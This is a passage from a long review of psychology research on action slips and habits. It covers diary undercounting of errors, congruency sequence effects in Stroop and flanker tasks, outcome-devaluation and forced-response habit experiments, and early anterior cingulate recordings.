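Memory lapses made up about a quarter of Sellen's collection. She decided that people detect them by a fundamentally different process and didn't analyse them further in that study. A lapse often involves no wrong-looking action or unusual outcome, so the person has to remember. Sellen found that the reminder could come from an association with something in the surroundings, a sense that a goal was unfinished, another thought, or a deliberate review of what needed doing.

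This kind of signal would help Norman reach the fish store, but the models of conflict and surprise don't supply it. Blavier and colleagues look for it in research on prospective memory, the memory for things one has yet to do. They cite experiments in which people responded faster to material from a task they still intended to perform than to neutral material or material from a cancelled task. Intentions may therefore stay more active in memory than other information. The psychologist Kurt Lewin had similarly compared an intention to a need that creates tension until the person satisfies it.

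If intentions do stay partly active, a habit that looks unopposed may still face some competition. A faint trace of the errand could produce a little conflict at the junction, or make a sign with a fish on it more noticeable. But the traces are evidently too weak to prevent every lapse, and people often remember the bread long after passing the shop, with nothing around them to prompt the thought.

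People can also lose track of whether they have done what they intended. They may then skip the action because they think it is done, repeat it because they think it isn't, or check. When asked about something they were supposed to do, they tend to check the result, such as whether there is sugar in the coffee, instead of trying to remember the action.

### What never reaches the diary

Diarists can't record slips that nobody noticed, so diaries can seriously undercount errors. In a 1962 hospital study that Alexander describes, an observer recorded 93 errors in giving medication, 37 percent of them omissions. The nine nurses who made the errors didn't notice any, so diaries kept by them would have missed all 93. Barker, who ran the study, used these observations to estimate that about 51,000 such errors happened in a year, during which staff filed 36 reports.

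People detect a much larger share of their errors on some other tasks. In 1984 Allwood asked 16 people to think aloud while they solved two statistics problems, and they detected 69 percent of their errors. They caught 87 percent of errors in execution, which resemble slips, but only 52 percent of errors in their method of solution. In a database task that Rizzo and colleagues studied in 1987, people detected 1,097 of 1,277 errors, or 86 percent. Because detection rates vary so much, no sensible correction would turn a diary count into a true count of errors.

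Some slips are also too minor to report. Alexander analysed reports that aviation staff submitted to a safety database and found relatively few slips. She suggests that pilots catch and correct most slips before they create an unsafe situation. Eldridge and colleagues note that diaries are similarly biased towards problems with serious consequences, and that people may forget some problems before they write them down.

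Questionnaires don't easily solve this. When Eldridge and colleagues asked 118 office staff about 21 kinds of memory problem, the kinds that people rated as more frequent were also the ones they rated as more severe, with a correlation of 0.97. The researchers doubted that respondents had separated frequency from severity.

Keeping a diary for longer may not help much, though the evidence is thin. *How long should a diary be kept?* (2014) compared people who kept diaries of memory errors for 7 days with people who kept them for 28, and found no significant difference in how many errors the two groups recorded in the first week.

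Diaries miss the slips that people correct earliest, which would be the most useful ones for testing conflict monitoring. Blavier and colleagues describe reaction-time experiments that measured muscle activity in the arms. Sometimes the muscle for the wrong response contracted slightly, too weakly to produce the response, before the person responded correctly. Several studies found ten times as many of these "error sketches" as actual errors, and they were more common when distracting items pointed to the wrong response. If something similar happens in everyday tasks, people may stop most slips before there is anything to write down. Conflict monitoring could be prompting many of those early corrections, so the small share of errors that Sellen's diarists caught from the action is only weak evidence against it.

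Diaries also leave out the occasions when a person successfully overrode the habit. Suppose two people each record three missed turns in a year. One made 50 trips to the store and missed 6 percent of the turns, while the other made four trips and missed 75 percent. Their diaries would look the same. Norman declined to give percentages even for the types of slip in his collection, because he thought they would mislead. He suggested that accurate figures would probably require video recordings of long stretches of ordinary behaviour, and someone to search them for errors. Even then, the recordings wouldn't show what people had intended, such as whether someone driving straight home had meant to buy fish.

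## Reaction-time experiments: does conflict tighten control?

Reaction-time experiments capture the successful overrides that diaries miss, because the experimenter knows the correct response on every trial and a computer records what the participant does. The computer also records changes too small for anyone to notice, such as a response that comes 30 milliseconds sooner because the previous trial was hard.

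If conflict makes the brain strengthen control, people should cope better with distraction when they have just met some, and they do. But psychologists have also found that the same results can occur without any change in control, and much of the research since 2003 has tried to distinguish between these two explanations.

### The trial after a conflict

Distractors interfere less after an incongruent trial than after a congruent one. Gratton, Coles and Donchin first reported this congruency sequence effect in *Optimizing the Use of Information* (1992), using the flanker task. Across the 203 experiments with response times in *Meta-analytic evidence for the complex mechanisms underlying congruency sequence effect* (Lee, Verhaeghen and colleagues, 2025), interference averaged 54 milliseconds and the sequence effect averaged 29. Interference was therefore roughly 69 milliseconds after a congruent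 trial and 40 after an incongruent one.

Part of the effect comes from congruent trials, which people do more slowly after an incongruent trial, as the 2001 flanker model did.

Gratton and colleagues explained the effect by expectation rather than conflict. They thought people expect the next trial to resemble the last one, and rely on the flankers or ignore them accordingly. Questienne and colleagues report that such expectations had a limited influence in later studies, mostly when the experimenter strongly encouraged or explicitly cued them. So expectation probably can't explain every sequence effect.

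In 2003 Mayr, Awh and Laurey pointed out that the effect could come from repeated stimuli. In a flanker task with two letters, people might press left for S and right for H. Only four rows of letters are possible, and the table shows what happens when each follows SSS or HSH.

| Previous row | Current row | Change of trial type | What repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSS | SSS | Congruent to congruent | Everything |
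| SSS | HHH | Congruent to congruent | Nothing |
| SSS | SHS | Congruent to incongruent | Flankers only |
| SSS | HSH | Congruent to incongruent | Middle letter only |
| HSH | HSH | Incongruent to incongruent | Everything |
| HSH | SHS | Incongruent to incongruent | Nothing |
| HSH | HHH | Incongruent to congruent | Flankers only |
| HSH | SSS | Incongruent to congruent | Middle letter only |

When the trial type stays the same, the flankers and the middle letter either both repeat or both change, but when it switches, only one of them repeats. Duthoo, Abrahamse and colleagues (2014), in *The heterogeneous world of congruency sequence effects*, explain why this affects reaction times. Memory briefly links each trial's letters and response, so a repeated flanker brings back the previous middle letter and response, which are now wrong. Undoing that link takes time, and it isn't necessary when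 everything repeats or everything changes.

Suppose a congruent trial takes 400 milliseconds, an incongruent one takes 450, and a partial repetition adds 20 to either. Interference is then 70 milliseconds after a congruent trial (470 − 400) and 30 after an incongruent one (450 − 420). The sequence effect in this example is 40 milliseconds, more than the average in Lee and colleagues' data, even though control hasn't changed. The sequence effect disappeared when Mayr and colleagues left exact repetitions out of their analysis.

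### Removing the repetitions

The obvious remedy is to use more letters or colours and analyse only the trials on which nothing repeats. Some studies that tried this no longer found the effect, while others still did. Duthoo and colleagues also point out that every exclusion leaves a smaller and less typical set of trials.

Adding colours creates another problem. If an experimenter paired four words and four ink colours at random, a quarter of the trials would be congruent. Most experimenters want half, so they show RED in red ink more often than in any other colour, and participants can learn that the word usually matches the ink. People rely on such a pairing more after a trial that fitted it. After RED in red ink, a participant may rely on the next word too, and respond quickly to BLUE in blue ink and slowly to BLUE in green. After RED in green ink, they rely on the next word less and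 the difference in speed shrinks, so the overall pattern also looks like a sequence effect.

Duthoo and colleagues describe a test of this in the Simon task, in which people respond to a feature such as colour and ignore its position on the screen. There were four possible responses, and the analysis excluded repetitions. The sequence effect appeared when half the trials were congruent but not when only a quarter were, the proportion at which position does not predict the response. This is a difficulty for conflict monitoring, but with three-quarters of the trials incongruent, participants may have kept control high throughout, which would hide any changes from one trial to the next.

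Later designs rule out both problems. James Schmidt and Daniel Weissman alternated left-right trials with up-down trials, so a participant might see a right-pointing distractor with a left-pointing target, and then an upward distractor with an upward target. Nothing from the first trial can recur on the second, and each distractor appears equally often with a matching target and with its opposite. The sequence effect still appeared. The result is more persuasive because Schmidt is a leading critic of conflict monitoring, who later wrote *Evidence against conflict monitoring and adaptation* (2018).

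Duthoo and colleagues found the effect in three tasks that controlled for repetitions and pairings. In one, people named pictures with words printed on them. All 120 combinations of picture and word were unique, so people could rely very little on memory of earlier trials.

Lee and colleagues pooled 311 experiments published between 1992 and 2023. They measured the effect relative to its variation between participants, so a value near 1 means that most people show it, whatever its size in milliseconds. The average was 1.28 in experiments that allowed repetitions and about three-quarters of that, 0.95, in the 99 that controlled for both repetitions and learned pairings.

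There are some grounds for caution. A statistical test found signs of publication bias, so small studies that found no effect may have gone unpublished, although a standard correction method detected no missing studies. The experiments also varied a great deal.

### Is it conflict that does it?

An effect that survives these controls could still have a cause other than conflict. If more conflict brings more control, one might expect tasks with more interference to show larger sequence effects. Lee and colleagues found practically no relationship between the two across the 203 experiments with response times (a correlation of −0.08). But those experiments differ in many other ways. Lee and colleagues would have preferred to correlate the two effects across the people within each study, but too few studies reported the figures.

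Conflict in one task also does little to tighten control in another. In experiments that mixed two tasks, the sequence effect averaged 1.54 within a task and only 0.27 between tasks. *Defining the Bounds of Cognitive Control*, a preregistered meta-analysis of 174 experiments, found a similar effect between tasks, 0.25. This effect was even smaller when the tasks required different kinds of response, such as speaking and pressing keys, or when the distraction came from a different feature of the stimulus.

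Even this small effect has been hard to detect reliably in single studies. In 2013 Kan and colleagues reported carry-over between verbal and perceptual tasks. FORRT's *To adapt or not to adapt*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records that Aczel and colleagues tried to repeat the findings in 2021 and, with one exception, could not. If the brain tightened control over everything whenever it met conflict, there should be more carry-over than this. Struggling with a confusing set of traffic lights would probably not have made Norman much more careful about the turn to the fish store.

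Researchers have also asked whether people must be aware of a conflict for it to affect the next trial. Questienne and colleagues describe an experiment by Kunde in which an arrow flashed before the target, half the time too briefly for anyone to see it. The sequence effect appeared only if the arrow on the previous trial had been visible. Other researchers then shortened the gap between trials, dropped the warning signal before each one, and found the effect after invisible arrows too. The trace of an unseen arrow may fade during a long gap.

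But people can feel that a trial was difficult without having seen why. In a study by Desender and colleagues, participants guessed whether an unseen arrow had matched the target, and they were right more often than chance. People might therefore adjust control in response to this sense of difficulty, not to the conflict between responses that causes it.

### When conflict is common

People also show less Stroop interference when conflict is frequent. Tzelgov, Henik and Berger (1992), in *Controlling Stroop effects by manipulating expectations for color words*, tested 96 students in eight groups of 12. Each student named the ink colours of 192 items. Some items were Hebrew colour words, half congruent and half incongruent, and the rest were neutral, either animal names or one letter repeated four times. The groups differed in how many items were colour words.

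| Share of colour words | Interference, animal names as neutral items | Interference, repeated letter as neutral item |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 115 ms | 97 ms |
| 75% | 117 ms | 117 ms |
| 50% | 143 ms | 172 ms |
| 25% | 244 ms | 196 ms |

Interference here is the difference between incongruent and congruent words. It roughly doubled as colour words became rare. The two groups in the top row saw no neutral items, so they did the same task. The 18-millisecond difference between them shows how much groups of 12 can differ by chance. The change down each column is much larger.

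Only responses to incongruent words became slower. Responses to congruent words stayed about the same, as did their speed advantage over responses to neutral items. Tzelgov and colleagues concluded that people suppress a word only when it interferes with naming the colour. This is hard to reconcile with models in which control strengthens colour naming as a whole, since that should reduce both the benefit from congruent words and the interference from incongruent ones.

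The experiment doesn't isolate conflict as the trigger, because the experimenter told each group roughly how many colour words to expect. Students who had been warned could have prepared before meeting any conflict. Rare colour words may also stand out more than common ones.

Most other studies vary the proportion of congruent to incongruent trials, which makes learned pairings a serious problem. In the mostly congruent simulated lists that Blais and colleagues used, each of four words appears 27 times in its own colour and three times in each of the other colours. Someone reading such a list can learn to say "blue" to BLUE, which speeds their response when the word is in blue and slows it when the word is in another colour. In the mostly incongruent lists, each word appears nine times in every colour, so the word gives no clue to its colour. Interference would therefore be larger in the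 mostly congruent lists even if the participant's control never changed.

Schmidt has argued for explanations of this kind, while *Robust evidence for proactive conflict adaptation in the proportion-congruent paradigm* (2022) argues that people do adapt to conflict. Experiments can distinguish the two accounts by using some words to make the list mostly congruent or mostly incongruent, then measuring interference on other words whose own pairings stay the same.

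In *Modulations of Response Activation Contribute to Block-Wide Control*, Weissman, Schmidt and Spinelli (2024) examined the same effect in four experiments with 192 participants, controlling for repetitions and pairings. A distractor arrow appeared before the target arrow. When the gap between them was 933 milliseconds, the distractor caused no interference overall, so according to conflict monitoring there should have been nothing to adapt to. But the proportion of incongruent trials still affected reaction times. In mostly incongruent blocks, people were slower on congruent trials than on incongruent ones.

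Narrowing attention can't explain this, because even a person who ignored the distractor completely would only do equally well on both kinds of trial. Weissman and colleagues suggest that participants used the distractor as a clue. If most trials are incongruent, a target that follows a right-pointing distractor will probably point left, and the gap between the two leaves time to prepare. In their last experiment, they found a similar difference in the force of people's responses just before the target appeared.

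This suggests that the signal is instead how well the distractor has been predicting the right response. Gratton and colleagues gave a similar explanation in 1992. Weissman and colleagues claim only that response preparation contributes when the distractor appears before the target, and attention may still shift too. But the same reversal occurs in the sequence effect when the gap is long, and tasks with an early distractor supplied 45 of the controlled experiments in Lee and colleagues' meta-analysis. Some of the best evidence for the sequence effect therefore comes from tasks in which people may be preparing responses instead of reacting to conflict. However, the size of the effect did not differ reliably between tasks in the controlled experiments.

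The effect of frequency also takes time to adjust when the list changes. Treittinger, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The asymmetric list shift effect*, note that people adapt rapidly when a mostly congruent list becomes mostly incongruent, and that adaptation to the reverse change isn't symmetrical. The 2001 feedback equation has a single setting for how quickly control rises or falls with conflict, so it doesn't obviously predict an asymmetry.

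### Control for particular words

In the 2003 study by Jacoby, Lindsay and Hessels, interference depended on how often each word appeared in its own colour, although the list as a whole was half congruent. A list used by Blais and colleagues shows why this is hard to explain with a single global signal. YELLOW and GREEN appear in their own colour 27 times and in another colour nine times, while for BLUE and RED the numbers are reversed. The words come in random order, so participants can't know before a trial whether the next word will be a mostly congruent or a mostly incongruent one. Any level of control set in advance must therefore be the same for both, and whatever causes the difference in interference must begin after the word appears.

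Blais and colleagues' revised model avoids this problem by adjusting attention separately for each ink colour. Comparing lists that are mostly congruent throughout with lists that are mostly incongruent throughout can't show whether control is item-level or global, because simulated interference differed between such lists by 43.1 processing cycles with item-level control and by 42.0 with global control.

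Learned pairings could explain the results here too, since BLUE appears in red ink three times out of four and a participant can learn to answer "red" when they see it. Blais and colleagues considered a related possibility, that people process frequent combinations faster. They rejected it because Jacoby and colleagues had estimated the influence of the word and the ink colour separately and found that only the word's influence changed. This is good evidence against faster processing of the whole stimulus, but weaker evidence against learned pairings, which would also work through the word. It doesn't entirely fit the revised model either, because that model adjusts attention to the colours.

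If conflict strengthens control only for the item that caused it, the sequence effect should appear only when that item repeats. In Blais and colleagues' simulations, removing repetitions eliminated the effect in the item-level model but left it unchanged in the global model. In people, the effect shrinks but doesn't disappear. Blais and colleagues therefore proposed combining the two kinds of control, and preliminary simulations of the combination reproduced all three patterns.

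Item-level control also needs a way to target the right item. In 2008, Tom Verguts and Wim Notebaert proposed that learning could do this without any part of the system having to identify which item caused the conflict. In their account, conflict briefly speeds up learning across the whole network, and learning strengthens the connections between units that are active together. On an incongruent trial, the units for the colour-naming task and the current ink colour are both active, so the connection between them strengthens the most.

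In a simplified version with invented numbers, each connection might grow by 0.2 × conflict × the activations of the two units it joins. Suppose conflict is 0.5 and the activations are 1.0 for the colour-naming unit, 0.9 for the blue-ink unit and 0.1 for the red-ink unit. The connection to blue grows by 0.09 and the connection to red by 0.01. Control becomes stronger mainly for blue, and only slightly for everything else. This would help explain why so little carries over to a second task, which activates different units.

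Conflict is still the signal in this account, but it strengthens whatever the person is currently trying to do. This works well in the laboratory, where people are nearly always trying to do the right task.

### After an error

Donald Laming reported in 1968 that people making rapid choices respond more slowly and more accurately on the trial after an error. In the 2001 theory, this happens because the conflict that follows an error makes people more cautious.

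But an error is usually a rare event as well as a conflict, so a person who slows down after one may be taking more care, or may just have been startled. In 2009 Notebaert and colleagues separated these possibilities by varying how often people made errors. People slowed down after whichever was rarer, errors or correct responses. In a second experiment they slowed down after rare tones that had nothing to do with the task. Notebaert and colleagues concluded that an unusual event draws attention away from the task, and that people need a moment to return to it.

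Their result in people parallels the simulation by Alexander and Brown, in which correct responses produced more surprise when errors were the norm. Slowing alone is therefore poor evidence of tighter control, because it could reflect caution, distraction or both after the same error. Better accuracy, which Laming also found, is stronger evidence, because there is no reason a startled person should do better than before.

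All these experiments measure how people adjust when they already know the right rule. Suppose someone in a Stroop experiment mishears the instructions and reads the words aloud instead of naming the ink colours. Stroop found that ink colour hardly interferes with reading, so this person would experience very little conflict and have little reason to suspect a mistake. If they did experience some and tightened control in response, they would only concentrate harder on reading.

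## Experiments that train a habit and then change what is right

Some experiments train people or animals to make a response that is rewarded, and then change the situation so that it no longer is. These experiments are closer to the case of the professor whose usual door was closed for renovations than Stroop or flanker tasks are, because in those tasks a response that is right at the beginning is still right at the end.

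In most of these experiments, participants are told about the change, so the experiments test how well people override a habit they know is wrong, not how they notice that it has become wrong.

### Making the reward worthless

The standard test of habit is outcome devaluation, which Adams and Dickinson developed with rats. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes how it works. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. It may press because it wants the food or because the sight of the lever now triggers pressing, and its behaviour looks the same either way.

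To find out which, the experimenters make the food unappealing while the rat is away from the lever, either by letting it eat a large amount or by pairing the food with a drug that causes nausea. Then they return the rat to the lever and count its presses. Rats with moderate training press less for food they no longer want, but rats with extensive training keep pressing, and researchers call this behaviour a habit.

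The lever delivers no food during this test. If it did, the rat could learn from the unwanted pellets that pressing had become pointless, and the experimenters couldn't tell whether it was using this new learning or what it already knew. Withholding food also limits what the test can show about noticing. A missing pellet may surprise the rat, but the food it still wants is missing too, so surprise can't explain why it would give up on one food and not the other.

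The slips-of-action test adapts this method for people. In de Wit and colleagues' version, participants learned by trial and error to press a left or right key for each of four logos, with a different coin as the reward for each logo. The experimenters then announced a stock market crash. Before each block of trials, a screen showed all four coins for ten seconds, with two crossed out as worthless. The logos then appeared for one second each, and participants had to press for those whose coins still had value and hold back for the others, where a press would cost them. A press for a worthless coin counted as a slip.

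The screen shows which coins are worthless, so participants don't have to discover this themselves. But they have to work out which coin goes with the logo, and what that coin is now worth, within one second.

### Five attempts to strengthen a habit

If repetition builds habits, people who train for longer should find it harder to stop. By 2018 only one experiment using outcome devaluation had shown this in people, a 2009 study by Tricomi and colleagues with 31 participants. De Wit and colleagues tried to produce the effect in five experiments between 2011 and 2016, but none succeeded.

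| What participants worked for | How it lost its value | Participants | Training compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a shock to either wrist | Experimenters disconnected one wrist | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per stimulus |
| Avoiding a loud noise in either ear | Experimenters removed one earpiece | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per stimulus |
| Coins | Experimenters announced the crash | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per stimulus |
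| M&Ms and corn chips | Participants ate their fill of one | 64 | About 1,900 or 8,600 presses |
| M&Ms and popcorn | Participants ate their fill of one | 51 | About 2,100 or 11,400 presses |

Longer training didn't reliably make people more persistent in any of the five experiments. In the shock experiment, participants cut their responses by 74 percent for the disconnected wrist and by 2 percent for the other wrist. In the popcorn experiment, pressing for the unwanted snack fell by about 1.4 presses per second relative to the other snack, whether people had trained for one day or three.

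The three experiments with coins and food gave moderate statistical evidence against an effect of training, while the results of the two avoidance experiments were less clear. De Wit and colleagues also note that participants kept responding to some extent for things they no longer wanted, especially in the food experiments. They may have had habits that three days of training could not measurably strengthen. In one diary study, a new habit took an average of 66 days to form, with a range from 18 to 254.

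A small difference in procedure might explain why the 2009 result differed. Tricomi and colleagues told participants only on the first day that they needn't press if they didn't want the food. Those who trained for one day heard this just before the test, while those who trained for three days had heard it two days earlier. De Wit and colleagues repeated the instruction every day. They suspect the difference is minor, but the original participants may have persisted partly because they forgot the instruction.

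The failures also raise doubts about what the test measures. A person may keep responding because the habit is strong or because the control that should override it is weak, and the number of presses is the same in both cases. De Wit and colleagues conclude that current tests of this kind mostly measure control. So when people with obsessive-compulsive disorder persist more than others in these tests, their habits may be no stronger than anyone else's, but harder for them to override.

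Some people may persist because they don't realise that the response is now wrong. *The evaluation of devaluation* argues that when a devaluation procedure works poorly, purposeful actions can look like habits. Six of the 43 people in the coin experiment seem to have misunderstood the instructions. In *Does time pressure reveal habits?* (Rafei, Suddell and colleagues, 2026), participants' knowledge of which stimulus led to which outcome fell from 93 to 79 percent over six days of training. Someone who has forgotten what a response is for may keep making it even after being told that its outcome is worthless.

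Results since 2018 have been mixed. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* found that repetition made responses feel more automatic without making people more likely to persist with them. *No evidence for increased habitual or decreased goal-directed action control* found no effect of acute stress on habitual or goal-directed control, although an earlier study had found one. In that experiment too, participants were told about the change, which was that they could no longer gain or lose points.

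*A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* reports that longer training did make participants less sensitive to devaluation. They trained through a game on their phones, in their everyday surroundings. The most engaged players practiced more and received more rewards than the others, yet they were more likely to stop when the outcome lost its value. So even when longer training has the intended effect, the amount of practice doesn't fully explain insensitivity to devaluation.

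### Catching the old response before it is replaced

People in these experiments may form habits but override them before acting on them. If so, a test that gives them enough time to do this will not reveal the habits. Hardwick, Forrence and colleagues (2019) tested this idea in *Time-dependent competition between goal-directed and habitual response preparation* by controlling how long people had to prepare a response.

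Twenty-two people learned which of four keys to press for each of four letters of the Phoenician alphabet. They practised for four days, with 1,000 trials a day, and became 81 milliseconds faster. On the fifth day the correct keys for two of the letters changed places. For comparison, the same people also learned a different set of letters, with hardly any practice before the same change.

The experimenters told participants to learn the new pairings and to take as long as they liked. Learning ended when participants had given five correct responses in a row to every letter. This took an average of 44 trials after four days of practice and 40 after minimal practice, a difference that could easily be due to chance. By this measure, four days of practice hadn't produced a habit.

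In the next test, participants heard four evenly spaced tones and had to press a key exactly on the fourth. The letter appeared at a random time up to 1,200 milliseconds before that tone. When it appeared just before the tone, they had to press before they had finished choosing, and the key they pressed showed which response was ready by then.

When participants had less than about 300 milliseconds to respond, they were guessing and got about a quarter of the trials right. With roughly 300 to 600 milliseconds, those who had practised for four days often pressed the old key for a letter that had changed. With more time, they pressed the old key less and the new key more. Over the first 300 milliseconds in which an accurate response was possible, the old response was 25 percentage points more common after four days of practice than after minimal practice. Over the next 300 milliseconds, the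 difference was 7 points.

Extra time didn't remove the habit completely. Even with 900 to 1,200 milliseconds to prepare, people were still more likely to press the old key if they had practised for four days.

Hardwick and colleagues explain the pattern with a model. The letter triggers preparation of the old response. The new response takes longer to prepare and replaces the old one once it is ready. The person makes whichever response is ready when it is time to press, and guesses if neither is.

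Let A be the probability that the old response has become available by a certain time, and B the probability that the new one has. If we leave out occasional errors and lapses, the model gives:

P(old key) = A(1 − B) + ¼(1 − A)(1 − B)

P(new key) = B + ¼(1 − A)(1 − B)

The last term in each line covers guesses among the four keys. The table uses invented values of A and B.

| Time to prepare | A | B | Presses old key | Presses new key | Presses another key |
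|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 ms | 0 | 0 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 400 ms | 0.8 | 0.2 | 68% | 24% | 8% |
| 600 ms | 1 | 0.7 | 30% | 70% | 0% |
| 900 ms | 1 | 1 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

This model fitted 17 of the 22 participants better than a model without a habit did. After minimal practice, the model without a habit fitted 21 of the 22 better. People made some errors even when they had plenty of time, so the full model allows for the new response occasionally failing to replace the old one.

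In a second experiment, 14 people practised for 20 days, or 20,000 trials. The habit now showed even when they could take their time. They needed 76 trials to learn the new pairings, and more often pressed the old keys by mistake. Under forced timing, the old response was 10 percentage points more common in the early period than after four days of practice.

The old response was ready sooner in the 20-day group than in the four-day group, which left more time for people to make it by mistake. The experiment detected no difference in how long the new response took to become available, so the habit did not seem to have become harder to override. When Hardwick and colleagues took the model they had fitted to the four-day data and changed only the speed of the old response, it closely predicted the 20-day group's peak in errors. People who had trained for 20 days also tended to respond quickly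 when they didn't have to, which made the old response more likely.

So a habit can be prepared without being expressed, and many of de Wit and colleagues' participants may have had habits that the tests couldn't detect. Wood and colleagues reached a compatible conclusion from a new analysis of action-slip data, in which habitual responses became active regardless of people's goals.

Hidden habits can also slow correct responses. *The evaluation of devaluation* describes work by Martínez-López and colleagues in which people who adjusted to a change still took longer to respond correctly if they had trained for longer. This delay would be expected if the old response were competing with the new one, and a conflict monitor could detect that competition.

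The model has no monitor. Participants have just learned the new response, so it becomes available and replaces the old one. If the keys had changed without their knowledge, B would stay at zero, and after the first few hundred milliseconds they would press the old key every time, however long they had to respond.

### Switching and holding back

Hardwick and colleagues asked people to replace one response with another, whereas the devaluation tests mostly asked them to withhold a response. Rafei and colleagues compared replacing and withholding under the same time limits. Participants guided a character who contacted four organisations by phone or by bicycle and was rewarded with pictures of faces or landscapes. They completed 1,440 training trials over six days.

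Before the test, the experimenters told one group of 29 people that Sam was now bored of one kind of picture, so they should stop contacting the organisations that led to it. They told another group of 28 that two organisations now preferred the other method of contact. Everyone had to respond on the last of three tones and had between 0.2 and 1.4 seconds to prepare.

The group that had to switch behaved much like Hardwick and colleagues' participants. They made the old response 19 percentage points less often when they had 0.5 to 0.8 seconds to respond than when they had less than 0.5 seconds, and about 27 points less often when they had more than 0.8 seconds. In the group that had to hold back, unwanted presses rose slightly with more time, though much of the rise came from two people who did the opposite of what they were told.

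People in this second group held back on about 83 percent of the relevant trials even when they had the least time. They also failed to press on about a fifth of the trials when they should have, so some of their success came from a general reluctance to press in a hurry. Rafei and colleagues corrected for this with an index on which 0 means perfect adjustment to the change and 1 means none. The index was 0.06 lower for holding back and 0.32 lower for switching when people had 0.5 to 0.8 seconds to prepare than when they had less than 0.5 seconds.

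A 2025 study by Du and Haith, which Rafei and colleagues discuss, offers an explanation. Preparing a response and initiating it may be separate habits. A person can prepare the old response without starting it, and so still perform correctly when the task is to do nothing. Du and Haith found that extra training made holding back harder only with pairings that people had learned long before the experiment, such as A with 1 and B with 2. A few days of practice may be too little to make someone start a response they have reason to withhold.

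Rafei and colleagues' comparison is limited because the two groups were different people and nobody trained for only a short time. It also allowed only two responses, so a random error looked the same as a habitual one. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that replacing a bad habit, for instance by chewing gum instead of smoking, may be easier than abstaining.

### A rare signal not to press

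People find it much harder to hold back from pressing a key once they have settled into a rhythm of pressing. This happens in the sustained attention to response task, in which participants press a key for every digit except 3. Robertson and colleagues introduced the task in 1997, and Manly and colleagues later used it to study everyday slips. *Go-stimuli proportion influences response strategy in a sustained attention to response task* reports that people typically press for 30 to 50 percent of the 3s but miss only 5 to 10 percent of the other digits.

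The version in *Longitudinal Study on Sustained Attention to Response Task (SART)* shows that the difficulty depends little on uncertainty. The digits 1 to 9 appear in order 23 times in about four minutes. Participants could therefore prepare for every 3, but many still lose attention and press when it appears.

Robertson and colleagues found that people speed up over the last few presses before an error. They took this as a sign that attention had drifted and pressing had become automatic. If they are right, the speeding up is a measurable warning of the error that people don't use.

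Other researchers doubt that lapses of attention explain most of the errors. People who generally press faster also make more errors, perhaps because a fast press leaves too little time to stop. Someone might choose to press fast while paying full attention. Seli, Jonker and colleagues (2013), in *Enhancing SART Validity by Statistically Controlling Speed-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, therefore propose ways to correct the error scores for speed. The two explanations are hard to separate because lapses of attention and a choice to press fast both produce fast presses followed by errors.

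Participants in this task are told the rule at the start, and it never changes. They have to remember it and recognise a 3, but they don't have to work out for themselves that pressing has become wrong. They still fail often, which suggests that an instruction loses much of its effect within minutes, as Norman's decision to buy fish did during his drive.

### Changes that nobody announces

An announcement may also make people more alert. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* notes that laboratory participants usually exert strong control, which can mask their habits. People have less reason to exert such control outside the laboratory.

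De Wit and colleagues describe a field experiment closer to everyday life, in which researchers gave people stale popcorn. In a cinema, those with a stronger habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate more of it, but in a meeting room the habit made no such difference. Each mouthful provided evidence that the popcorn was stale, so nobody had to be told. The result shows that a familiar setting can keep a habit going even when the outcome is poor and the evidence is immediate. But the amount eaten can't show whether people failed to notice the taste or noticed it and kept eating.

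Contingency degradation could test more directly whether people discover that a habit no longer fits. The experimenter reverses the link between response and reward, so that responding now prevents the reward. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) found that this test doesn't reveal trained habits in people either (*The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*).

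Even without a habit, people could find it hard to discover that pressing now prevents the reward. In de Wit and colleagues' New York experiment, a snack became available about every ten seconds, and people who trained for one day pressed about three times a second whenever a button was active. Only about one press in 30 therefore earned a snack even while pressing still worked, so an unrewarded press was no surprise. To discover the change, a person has to stop pressing for a while and see what happens, and a habit makes stopping less likely.

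In the task by Hassin and colleagues, the correct choices changed without warning, so participants had to discover the change themselves. However, they had learned the original choices during the same task rather than over days or weeks.

Experimenters could run a stronger test by training people for 20 days, as Hardwick and colleagues did, then swapping two keys without telling them and continuing to mark each response right or wrong. If people detect the change through conflict, they should show no sign of trouble before their first error, because the new response doesn't yet compete with the old one. If they detect it through surprise, the first unexpected "wrong" should be enough to make them slow down or try another key. If they rely on the habit's recent record, as in theories of arbitration, they should need several errors before they change. Hardwick and colleagues' relearning phase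 comes close to this design, but their participants knew from the start that they had new pairings to learn.

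## Brain recordings: what the anterior cingulate responds to

Key presses and reaction times show only the effects of an override signal, if the brain has one. Researchers have looked for the signal itself, especially in the anterior cingulate cortex (ACC). Functional MRI locates activity to within a few millimetres, but it tracks blood oxygen, which changes several seconds after neural activity does. Scalp electrodes track electrical activity by the millisecond but locate it only roughly. Electrodes inside the brain can record single neurons, but surgeons place them in people only when there is already a medical reason to do so.

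### New pairings and rehearsed answers

The ACC is active in so many tasks that their common factor is hard to identify. Botvinick and colleagues thought it was conflict, and two of the older findings they reviewed are directly relevant to habits.

In 1993 Paus and colleagues had people practise answering three visual stimuli with three eye movements, then changed which movement went with which stimulus. The ACC was more active with the new pairings than with the practised ones, and the same was true when people answered by pressing buttons or speaking. The experiment resembled the key-swapping one by Hardwick and colleagues, but with brain scanning. The older type of scanner they used averaged activity over many responses, so it couldn't show whether the ACC became active before, during or after each one.

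The other finding comes from a task in which people see a noun and say a verb that goes with it. The ACC is active when the nouns are new, but Raichle and colleagues found in 1994 that the activity was no longer detectable after people had gone through the same list several times. It returned with a new list. On the conflict account, a new noun activates several verbs, while a rehearsed one activates only the usual answer. Barch and colleagues later found more ACC activity when people answered "bell" with a weakly associated verb such as "hear" than with a strongly associated one such as "ring".

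Activity in the anterior cingulate fell as the answers became routine. But rehearsal also makes the task faster and less effortful, so the drop doesn't show that conflict was the cause.

### Errors and difficult correct responses

By the mid-1990s researchers suspected that the ACC detected errors by comparing the response a person made with a record of the correct one. Norman had proposed something similar for slips. In 1998 Carter and colleagues, several of whom later proposed the 2001 theory, tried to separate error detection from conflict monitoring by looking at correct responses that had been hard to get right.

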